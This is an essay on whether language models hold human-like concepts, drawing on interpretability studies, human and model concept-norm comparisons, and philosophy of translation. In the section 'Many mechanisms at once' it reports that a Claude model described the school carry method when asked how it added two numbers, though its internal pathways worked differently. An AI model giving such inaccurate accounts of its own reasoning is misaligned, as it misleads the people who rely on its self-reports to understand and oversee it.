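The experiment for the third level concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on part of the addition table for a clock with 113 hours, without giving it any rules. It soon got all the training examples right but did badly on other sums, as expected if it had memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on sums outside that set rose to nearly 100 percent.

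Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned to do. On an ordinary clock with 12 hours, the method would go like this. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2. The network never has to subtract 12, because going around the circle does it. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which it can combine by a formula from trigonometry:

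cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then gives every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore does the same calculation on circles that turn faster. If a circle turns three times as fast, each hour is 90 degrees. This separates 2 from its neighbors but puts 6 and 10 at the same point as 2. Adding the scores solves both problems:

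| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The real network used five speeds. The researchers switched off either this circuit or everything else at various points in training, and found that the circuit had formed gradually alongside the memorized sums. Accuracy on new sums jumped when training, which penalized large weights, removed the memorized sums.

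The network learned to add by replacing a list of examples with a rule that also covers cases outside the list, whereas a pocket calculator adds by a rule that engineers gave it. Beckmann and Queloz think this shows that the network grasps the principle, though they call its grasp "crystallized" because the circuit stops changing when training ends.

Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, explains what this leaves open with the example of two systems that have the same map of a town and the same method of finding routes. When both receive reports about a new town, one draws a new map and the other goes on using the old one. No question about the old town, however hard, could have revealed this difference. Likewise, the clock circuit doesn't show that a trained network could work out a new principle from a few examples, and the bridge feature doesn't show that a model could acquire a new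 concept.

Larger models also use circles, but not always the ones people expect. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same 28 units that it uses for ordinary sums, and only later turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions, and rotating around that circle would be the obvious method.

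### Many mechanisms at once

A large model rarely relies on a single, tidy circuit. When an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the final digits to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some principled and some shallow, that run in parallel with little central control. The shallow ones sometimes override the principled ones. Researchers found a circuit in one model that correctly judged whether an argument was valid from its form alone. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences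 were. In another case, GPT-2 learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones well, but it relied partly on actors' names. Replacing an actor's name with that of an actor whose films usually got the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, this makes machine understanding unlike ours. People can override their shortcuts, and they look for a few principles that explain many facts. We also expect someone who can explain a rule to be able to follow it. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme, and when asked, it said those words don't rhyme.

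But people also prefer valid arguments with believable conclusions, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. They don't always know how they reached an answer, either. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they said they chose based on quality, and none mentioned the position.

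In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many mechanisms, and that different pathways in the brain can do the same job. They now say the difference is that people coordinate these mechanisms better than models do. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws can work with a pencil, testing the pieces against each other until they fit. Models can do something similar when they write out intermediate steps. In one experiment, a model without training in step-by-step reasoning already had internal states for planning, checking and backtracking. Adding a simple classifier to choose which of these states to activate next closed most of the gap with a fully trained reasoning model. So the difference looks like one of degree, and many of the clearest failures come from older models or from models that had to answer immediately.

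Queloz and Beckmann also warn against concluding that a model doesn't understand something just because it uses a shortcut. Neither of the pathways a model uses to add 36 and 59 would be enough alone, but together they give the exact answer. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands a task in a given case if some combination of mechanisms that fit the structure of the problem controls its answer. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to trust an answer. It also means that a model may use one set of mechanisms to define "cooperate" perfectly and another to decide what to do in a shared task, so the question of whether it "has the concept" may not have a single answer.

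### Concepts or likely answers

Researchers also look for directions that represent whether an answer is correct, biased or safe. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such directions don't represent those concepts. They define an answer basin as all the ways a model could give the same answer to a question, and the basin's mass as the total probability of those replies. For example, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney" belong to the same basin. Models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a probe that seems to detect correctness may only be detecting probability.

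To separate correctness from probability, Yu and colleagues trained pairs of probes to pick out correct answers. The first probe in each pair learned from questions where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and the second from questions where the model gave it a lower probability. They tested both on the same new questions and compared them with a baseline that chose the answer whose words had the highest average probability under the model. Across four models and three sets of questions, the first probe always beat the baseline and the second always did worse than it. They also trained probes on wrong answers only, to pick the more probable of two. On science questions, one of these probes chose the correct answer 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the baseline.

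Steering gave a similar result. In one model, Yu and colleagues built a direction from the difference between correct and wrong answers and pushed the activations along it. This favored whichever answer the model had already assigned a higher probability, whether it was correct or wrong.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who trains a probe on right and wrong answers and calls the result a concept, but they don't show that the models lack the concept. In the questions where correct answers were unlikely, a probe could have matched its labels by tracking either correctness or low probability. It evidently tracked probability, which shows that probability was easier to read, but the model may also have represented correctness. The answer a model rates most likely may also be the one it treats as correct. If so, a direction for what the model treats as correct would also point the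 wrong way whenever the model was mistaken. (This problem is more acute for truth probes.) Yu and colleagues' argument also doesn't cover the bridge feature, which responds to a photograph before there is any question to answer.

Steering can also be unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) notes that it often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, in particular cases. Using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between examples with and without a behavior pointed in roughly the same direction. When they didn't, a single direction was probably too simple to describe the behavior.

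A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing what the model does. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker compared many directions in three models, holding side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected the concept changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the simple difference between averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. If steering with a probe's direction fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

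Feucht and colleagues separated concepts from likely answers for the months, using a test where the two predict different results. They copied part of the model's internal state from the question about six months after August into the processing of an ordinary sum. If that state had just been a group of likely answers, "February" should have become more likely. But copying it never made any month more likely, and the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model had computed a number that was not an answer to the original question.

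Researchers could test "cooperate" in a similar way. They would write stories in which Ann either cooperates with Ben or doesn't, and look for a direction in the model's activations at the end of each story, before any question appears. They would then shift the activations along that direction in new stories and ask both "Could Ben rely on Ann?" and "Did Ann let Ben down?" They would choose the new stories so that, without the shift, "yes" was the more likely answer to each question about half the time. If the direction represents cooperation, the shift should make "yes" more likely for the first question and "no" more likely for the second, whichever answer was more likely before. If the direction only tracks likely answers, the shift should make whichever answer was already more likely even more so.

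## Measured agreement between human and machine concepts

A direction for cooperation in a model's activations could represent something quite unlike the human concept. Researchers measure how similar human and machine concepts are by asking people and models the same questions about words and comparing the answers.

### Lists, ratings and correlations

One method is to ask people what comes to mind when they read a word. For "sympathy", a person might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Researchers sort these answers by kind. A hug is something you can see and feel, friends are part of a social situation, joy is a feeling, and the sun is only loosely linked to sympathy. The other method is to ask for ratings, such as how strongly someone relates "sympathy" to human emotion on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings show what people think about a feature that the question names, but not which features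 they would mention without prompting.

Both methods give each word a number. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentages of answers that name feelings:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| theory | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| argument | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| nightmare | 70 | 40 | 70 |

A common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

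x is the people's figure for a word, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y over all the words. People's figures differ from their average of 40 by −30, 0 and 30. Model A's figures differ from their average by −20, 0 and 20, and Model B's by 0, −30 and 30.

- People and Model A: (600 + 0 + 600) / √(1800 × 800) = 1
- People and Model B: (0 + 0 + 900) / √(1800 × 1800) = 0.5

Feelings appear half as often in Model A's responses as in people's, but the correlation is perfect because the two sets of figures rise and fall together from word to word. Model B's responses include feelings as often as people's do overall, but for different words, so its correlation is low. A model can therefore have a low correlation without an overall shortage of feelings, or a shortage without a low correlation.

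### The grounding gap

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 language models for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns. They compared the answers with lists that Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer had collected for *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (2018). Those lists came from 60 German-speaking volunteers at Ulm University, with ten people answering for each word. Each model answered ten times for each word, in English, and another model sorted its answers into four kinds. These are the percentages for people and for three leading models of early 2026:

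| | Senses and movement | Feelings and internal states | Social situations | Word associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 32.5 | 7.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 47.9 |

Word associations include loose links, such as "sun" for "sympathy", and other abstract words, such as "karma". All three models produced far more word associations than people did, and far fewer words about feelings.

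Chlapanis and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's answers and people's for each of the four kinds of property, and averaged the results. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at about 0.38. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The researchers estimate that two groups of people compared with each other would have scored 0.97. Even for properties involving the senses and movement, which models mentioned about as often as people did, GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.33, because it often mentioned them for different words than people did, like Model B in the invented example. Although the models came from several companies, their answers were much more like one another's than like people's.

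A second experiment used 235 other abstract words and a different task, in which people and models gave five clues so that a partner could guess the word. The best model scored 0.37, and the human score was 0.92. On 119 concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, and the human score was again 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. It seems safer to say that the gap is wider for abstract words, because even the best model was well below the human score on concrete ones.

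Several simple explanations don't fit the results. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, and Qwen3 8B, small enough to run on a good laptop, came within 0.002 of the top score in the first experiment. Having people sort the answers made little difference. Asking for twelve properties instead of four helped some models slightly. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 0.34. Telling them to recall their own experiences lowered the scores of all three models Chlapanis and colleagues tried it on.

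Part of the gap between the models' lists and people's may come from training the models to follow instructions, and not from how they learned the words. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two instruction-trained models with versions that had only been pretrained. Given the same prompt, the pretrained versions scored 0.41 and 0.45, and the instruction-trained versions scored 0.37 and 0.36. The pretrained versions also mentioned feelings more often, but they were still far from the human figure.

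### How much individual people agree

The human figure of 0.92 makes the models look worse than they are. It is the agreement between the averages of two panels of about 30 people, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Statisticians use the Spearman–Brown formula to relate the reliability of an average to the number of people in it. Applied to the second experiment, it gives a rough estimate of the correlation between two individuals:

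0.924 / (30 − 29 × 0.924) ≈ 0.29

One person's answers should correlate with the average of a whole panel at about 0.52, the square root of 0.29 × 0.92. This is the fairer comparison for a single model, and the best model's 0.37 is still lower, even though averaging over ten attempts should have helped it. The models therefore seem to be further from the human average than a typical person is, although a typical person's correlation would also be well below 0.92.

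### What models know when someone asks

Chlapanis and colleagues also had the 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including color, taste, emotion, morality and time. The human ratings came from 328 Americans in a study by Troche, Crutch and Reilly, *Defining a Conceptual Topography of Word Concreteness* (2017). The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people.

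The rating task included many concrete nouns, which might have made it easier. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the 93 words and three kinds of property that the two tasks shared. On average, the models reached 78 percent of the human figure for ratings but 32 percent for lists.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to examine features inside two of Google's models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. They recorded each feature's activity just before the models listed a noun's properties, then compared it with people's ratings of the nouns. On most rating scales, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. In the smaller model, strengthening a feature that tracked social ratings raised the share of social properties in its lists by 14.7 percentage points. Strengthening a feature for internal states raised the share of internal-state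 properties by 9.4 points.

The models mostly do well on the ratings, so they have information about which words people connect with feelings when they are asked for it. The features suggest that, at least in the two Gemma models, some of this information is already active when the model is about to write a list. The models seem to have the information but make little use of it unless asked.

The features provide weaker evidence than the ratings because both models belong to the Gemma family and the features didn't match the scales exactly. For example, Chlapanis and colleagues asked a model to describe one of the features that tracked ratings for time, and its description was about advantages and setbacks.

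### Smells, hands and feet

Earlier models did much worse on ratings that involved the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales measured qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured the role of the senses, including smell and touch, and five measured how much people experience something through actions of the feet, hands, mouth, torso or head.

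They tested whether a model agreed with one person less than another person did. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. The six sensory and action comparisons all involved GPT-4, which also showed no evidence of lower agreement on any of the first seven scales.

Xu and colleagues think that language alone gives a poor representation of the senses and of movement, and that training on images helps. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 had learned from images, and its advantage was greatest on scales closely connected with vision. But the two models also differed in other ways. In the tests by Chlapanis and colleagues, six of the strongest models had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with people on the senses. Qwen3 8B, which learned only from text, scored 0.81, while a version that also handles images scored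 0.30. A model can evidently learn a great deal from text about which things people see, smell and touch.

Movement still looks like a weakness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with people was only 0.12, though the wording of the question may partly explain this. Troche and colleagues asked people how far they related each word to "my own self-generated movement". A group of nouns that included "knife", "cup" and "lamp" got an average rating of 1.8 out of 7, while a group that included "love", "trust" and "hope" got 4.3. People don't move more when they hope than when they use a knife, so they probably weren't taking the question literally. A model that did take it literally would correlate poorly with people even if it had accurate information about how they use knives. Xu and colleagues' questions about particular parts of the body are less open to this misunderstanding.

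Chlapanis and colleagues report averages over many words and give no separate scores for "truth" or "cooperation". The closest word in Troche and colleagues' results is "trust". People gave the group of words that includes "trust" high ratings for thought (5.4), positive or negative feelings (5.2), morality (4.8) and relationships between people (4.3), and low ones for color (2.2) and touch (2.0). The strongest models predict people's ratings well for thoughts, feelings, morality and relationships. If "cooperation" is like "trust", these models would probably predict that people connect it with feelings, but they may not include those feelings in a list.

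### Which one doesn't belong

Researchers can also compare concepts without asking for properties. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third item affects how people compare the other two. Given a table, a tomato and milk, the tomato and milk belong together as food. If wine replaces the table, milk may go with the wine, since both are drinks. Many such choices reveal which similarities people notice in different situations.

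*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues analyzed 4.7 million of these judgments about 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. For each group, they looked for a small set of numbers describing each object that would predict the choices, and ended up with 66. Many were easy to interpret, such as one for how closely an object is related to animals. The models' numbers agreed closely with people's, although both models are now old. This is good evidence that models can sort objects much as we do, but the objects were things like aardvarks and zucchini, so the study provides little evidence about truth or cooperation.

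A model can also agree with people on one task but be inconsistent across tasks. Suresh and colleagues tested GPT-3 in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). GPT-3's odd-one-out choices implied similarities between objects that accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the similarities implied by people's lists of features. But its ratings of the similarity between pairs of objects accounted for less than half of the variation in the similarities implied by its own odd-one-out choices and feature lists. People's answers were much more consistent across the three tasks.

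GPT-3 is long out of date, but the difference between lists and ratings in Chlapanis and colleagues' tests suggests that a newer model's agreement with people depends heavily on the task. A single figure for how similar a model's concepts are to ours would hide this variation.

### People who have never seen red

If different associations were enough to show a difference in meaning, many people would mean different things by ordinary words. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research at Johns Hopkins University which found that people born blind, who have never seen a color, knew that two bananas are likely to be the same color, and why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they could work out what to expect of the colors of completely new objects, much as sighted people do. These findings contradict an old idea, going back to John Locke, that someone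 born blind could never really understand color words.

Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age thought red was heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

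*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers. Participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each of 100 things through each of six senses. The average ratings for vision, 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, did not differ reliably. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, 3.35 compared with 2.74.

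Speed and colleagues asked about "people" because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for everything visual. The blind participants could then give high ratings for vision without having seen anything. Language models are in a similar position. Xu and colleagues, for instance, asked them how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model that scores well on such questions can report what people experience, but its score doesn't show that it experiences anything itself.

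Blind and sighted people sometimes disagree about visible things. Speed and colleagues mention an earlier study in which both groups judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. The two groups mean the same thing by "bear" but have different beliefs about how big bears are. If a zookeeper told a blind woman what a grizzly weighs, she would presumably take this as new information about the animal she already had in mind.

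The brains of blind and sighted people can also process words differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people blind from birth, a part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language. Despite this difference, most of us would still think we can tell a blind friend what color her shirt is.

These cases show that people can lack a sense or have different associations and still mean the same thing as others by most words about visible things, though the concept of how red looks may be an exception. They don't show that a language model means what we mean by "red", because a blind person has much more in common with a sighted person than a model does. She has peeled bananas, and she has spent her life among people who talk to her about the things around them.

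### Breakfast and blue

Sighted people also differ from one another. *Beyond concreteness* points out that average ratings can hide sharp disagreements between raters. When asked whether "game" is concrete or abstract, some people think of a physical activity and others of something more abstract. A model that gave a middle rating would match the average of these two groups but agree with neither.

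Cultures differ as well. A traditional Japanese breakfast includes rice, grilled fish and miso soup, so Japanese and English people would probably list very different properties for "breakfast", even though they would both be talking about the first meal of the day. The human figure of 0.97 for the first set of lists doesn't account for such differences, because it estimates how well two groups of volunteers like those in Ulm would agree. We would need lists from other countries and age groups to know how much of the gap between people and models also exists between groups of people.

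Two words can also have similar associations but refer to different things. English speakers use "blue" for both a pale sky and dark ink. Russian has no single everyday word for both, and uses "goluboy" for the lighter color and "siniy" for the darker one. An English speaker thinking of "blue" and a Russian speaker thinking of "siniy" might both mention the sea, ink and cold, but the Russian speaker wouldn't normally call the pale sky "siniy". Comparing their lists of associations might miss this difference, but showing them color samples and asking which ones their word applies to could reveal it.

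The scores from lists and ratings therefore mainly measure conceptions, and only imperfectly. Recchia and Jones warn in *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* that lists of properties do not directly show what people have in mind, since some aspects of a concept are hard to put into words. A more useful test of whether a model's "cooperation" refers to what ours does would be to give the model descriptions of people working together, and see which ones it counts as cooperation and how it responds when someone disagrees.

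On an inferentialist view, a large enough difference in conception could amount to a difference in meaning. But the lists are weak evidence even of that, because a model that leaves feelings out may still draw the right inferences about them when asked. The more practical worry is that nobody will ask about feelings. A manager who wants help merging two teams might hope that a model would mention resentment without a reminder. Lists for single words can't show whether it would, since a model that produces "contract", "bond", "rock" and "loyalty" for "trust" may still mention hurt feelings when the manager describes a quarrel.

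## Concepts that human language cannot express

All of these comparisons start from human words, so they can't reveal a concept that no human word expresses. To find such a concept in a machine, someone would have to work without a shared vocabulary. Philosophers considered this situation long before language models existed, usually by imagining a person who has to translate a completely unknown language.

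### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether he agrees. She also has to find out which of his responses mean yes and no. He often answers "Evet" or "Yok", so she repeats his own remarks back to him. If he usually replies "Evet", it probably means "yes".

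A speaker of an unfamiliar language might agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?" The word could still refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to a rabbit's attached parts. The speaker's answers would be the same, because those stages and parts are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other.

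The linguist chooses "rabbit" because she assumes that the man, like her, has a short word for rabbits but not for stages of rabbits. That assumption is sensible for a person but less safe for a network that takes in each photograph as a grid of small squares, since a state that tracks parts of a rabbit might be more useful there than one that tracks the whole animal.

### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

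Donald Davidson developed this thought experiment into a general account of interpretation. The man's remark helps the linguist only if he believes there is a rabbit in front of him. If he were usually wrong about his surroundings, or usually joking, she could learn nothing from what he said. Under Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters must therefore assume that a speaker is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs. The method also requires the speaker to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and to respond to the world in mostly sensible ways.

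Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of a system of concepts completely different from ours. He treats a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so a completely different scheme would be a language with no significant part that we could translate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Speech requires many precise beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intend to represent himself as believing it.
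2. We are unlikely to be able to attribute such precise attitudes to a speaker unless we can translate his words.
3. So if we could translate nothing, we would have no good reason to think that we were dealing with speech.

Davidson questions whether we could identify a language we cannot translate by relying on intermediaries. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had translated their statement correctly.

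Davidson's argument is about what we could recognize, and something may have meaning even if a particular listener could never discover that it does. A dog can't tell that a radio play is about a murder. The argument also does little to rule out partial failures of translation. A child who overhears her parents discussing a mortgage can't put "amortization" into words she knows, but she understands "house", "money" and "pay", so she can tell that they are talking about something. Davidson accepts that new ideas, such as simultaneity in relativity theory, can transform a whole science, but he holds that a single language can still describe these changes.

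### Two ways for translation to fail

Alien content is content that a system can represent but human language does not or cannot express. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have it. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and many other sources. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that doctors haven't named yet. But it might cut across our categories of disease, weather and violence, and we would struggle to work out even what kind of thing to look for.

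We would at least know that the system was sorting things into those that have some feature and those that don't, as an adjective does. In another example, we would not know even that. An AI system makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. Its maps come to use an unfamiliar geometry and to mix space, time and politics. What each symbol represents depends on all the others. Eventually, people might not recognize them as maps.

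Even when a system's output is in English, it may not mean what an English speaker would mean by it. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be using our words for a category of its own. Cappelen and Dever suggest that GPT-3's sentences, if they had any content, might express something like a constraint on probabilities rather than a claim that can be true or false.

A follower of Davidson could reply that we can always apply his method and get a translation. Cappelen and Dever disagree. We might apply the method and see that the system was sorting things intelligently, but find that none of our categories matched its distinctions. Or we might be unable to apply the method at all, because the system had no beliefs or desires for us to interpret charitably.

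*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) repeats the second reason, although most of the book argues that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires. If ChatGPT has them, Davidson's method can at least start with it, and the second reason applies only to simpler systems, such as one that scores loan applications. The first reason is compatible with what Davidson says about partial failure, because the system that studies lifespans has one category we lack among thousands of records we can read.

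The map-maker is a more serious challenge to Davidson. Suppose delivery robots reliably reach the right addresses with the map-maker's maps and get lost without them. That would be good evidence that the maps represent the town, even if nobody could read them. Davidson could point out that we would be relying on our own description of the robots as looking for addresses. But describing in English what a map is for is much easier than translating the map.

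### Bridging

Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to communicate if translation is impossible. The first, which they call bridging, is to find something in our language that corresponds to the alien content without having the same meaning. The simplest bridge is similarity, as when two people think of Aristotle in different ways but still understand each other well enough. Another is overlap. A description of a painting leaves a lot out, but what it includes may be part of what the painting shows.

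Philosophers have already found ways to connect more distant kinds of content. According to expressivists, some utterances express a state of mind rather than describe the world, as "ouch" expresses pain. "I am in pain" describes something and can be false, so its content differs from that of "ouch". But anyone who takes "ouch" as a report of pain will know when to fetch a bandage. This connection works because we know what people use both utterances for, and it would be harder to find one for a system whose purposes we didn't understand.

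A rough match may also leave out what matters most. Suppose the system in the lifespan example flags 200 homes, and the closest English description is "damp", which seems accurate because 180 of them are damp. If the damp is harmless and the real factor is something else that all 200 homes share, the town will waste its money drying out walls.

Cappelen and Dever discuss a case with higher stakes, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Nobody could give this law to a system that lacked the concepts of injury and harm. Cappelen and Dever propose looking for a concept the system does have that depends on facts about human flourishing. That would be a start, but the concept might cover broken bones but not humiliation, and it could pass many tests before anyone noticed.

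### Borrowing the concept

The other remedy, integration, is to take the alien concept into our own language. We might introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the system is detecting when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways of doing this:

- "Gloobish" could mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy to arrange but tells us almost nothing. Someone who knew no Greek could equally well decide that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would understand Homer no better.
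- "Gloobish" could stand for the feature itself, with the system only fixing which feature that is. The new word would then have the content that the system's own signal has.

They want the second result but doubt that we could easily get it. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her and thinking she knows more than we do, but a machine may not be a suitable object of respect or know anything. Deference also fixes what words mean among people, but it might not do so between people and machines. For example, if the system's words got their meaning from conventions of trust and truthfulness, we could join those conventions only if machines can take part in them.

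These worries seem exaggerated for categories. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing in his laboratory and named the unknown cause "X-rays". For the name to work, he needed only that a single kind of thing was causing the glow and that he could investigate it further. If the red light also responds to one kind of thing, we can name that thing in the same way and then study it. Chess grandmasters have learned to use concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program. The method is much less promising for the map-maker, whose symbols may not stand for separate things we could name one by one.

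### Quartz crystals and haircuts

Cappelen and Dever think that the way an AI system's outputs get their content might be alien too. They call this possibility alien metasemantics. If our words get their meanings from our intentions, and a machine has no intentions, then its words must get their meanings in some other way or have none. Alien metasemantics is separate from alien content, since an unfamiliar process might give a machine's words familiar meanings.

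The danger is that anything could then count as meaningful. Suppose Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, follows no conventions and belongs to no chain of speakers. Alex replies that those are requirements for people, and that rocks say things because of the position of their quartz crystals.

Cappelen and Dever answer with a comparison to recessions. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so people without money or banks could still have one if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives the rock's "statement" its content must help explain why it would be true in some situations and false in others, which the crystals can't do.

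One of Cappelen and Dever's own suggestions looks doubtful by this standard. GPT-3 learned partly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and they wonder whether the way the archive extracts and stores text could help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". But the archive's software would handle a page the same way whether snow was white or green, so what people wrote on the pages is a much better candidate for determining that meaning.

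For content so alien that it has no truth conditions, Cappelen and Dever ask what purpose content serves. We use names, for example, to pass on information about things we can't easily keep track of ourselves, which may be why a name's history matters more than what each speaker believes about its bearer. They imagine an AI system that helps run the world economy. The supposed contents of its outputs are probabilities over strategies in certain games. They think these could count as contents if attributing them let us judge how well the system was guiding the economy and adjusting itself to do so. We already use content in a similar way to judge whether people's actions and changes of mind are reasonable.

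This helps to rule out the rock, but it may include too much. An engineer can judge how well a suspension bridge is working from the tension in its cables, yet nobody thinks the cables express anything. Such a purpose would have to involve something more, perhaps that the system can be wrong about the world and correct itself.

Cappelen and Dever also accept that a machine's contents might share no purpose with ours. They would then look for common ground at a still more general level, and so on without limit. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund doubts that there is an endless series of facts, each determining how the next one determines meaning. He suggests a simpler picture, with one general theory of what gives any expression its meaning and more specific theories for particular languages. Alex's theory of rocks would then have to follow from a theory that also works for people, which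 would make it much harder to defend.

### Different structure

Eklund also thinks that Cappelen and Dever's examples include three quite different kinds of strangeness:

- A language might have a strange word of a familiar sort. Nelson Goodman invented "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before it. No ordinary English word means this, but "grue" is still an adjective.
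- A language might build its sentences from parts that are nothing like names, adjectives or verbs.
- A language might describe the world without having anything that is true or false.

For Eklund, a language with "grue" isn't alien, because its structure is the same as that of English. Logic has a simple example of a difference in structure, which he mentions in *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024). Take the argument "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; so Socrates is mortal." Propositional logic has one letter for each whole statement, so the argument comes out as:

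p, q, therefore r

Nothing in these letters shows why the conclusion follows. Predicate logic has separate symbols for individuals, for properties and for "all":

∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x)), Human(s), therefore Mortal(s)

The repeated parts now show why the conclusion follows. Adding more letters to propositional logic wouldn't show this, because the logic lacks an entire kind of expression.

Eklund imagines an explorer who returns from a planet whose inhabitants have successful science. Their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nobody can rewrite its sentences using anything like our names and predicates. It is hard to give a convincing example of such a language. In a language whose sentences contain only names, "Socrates Plato" might mean that Socrates is identical to Plato, but English can already express that. If the language's inventor can't explain what the sentence means,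 we may doubt that it means anything.

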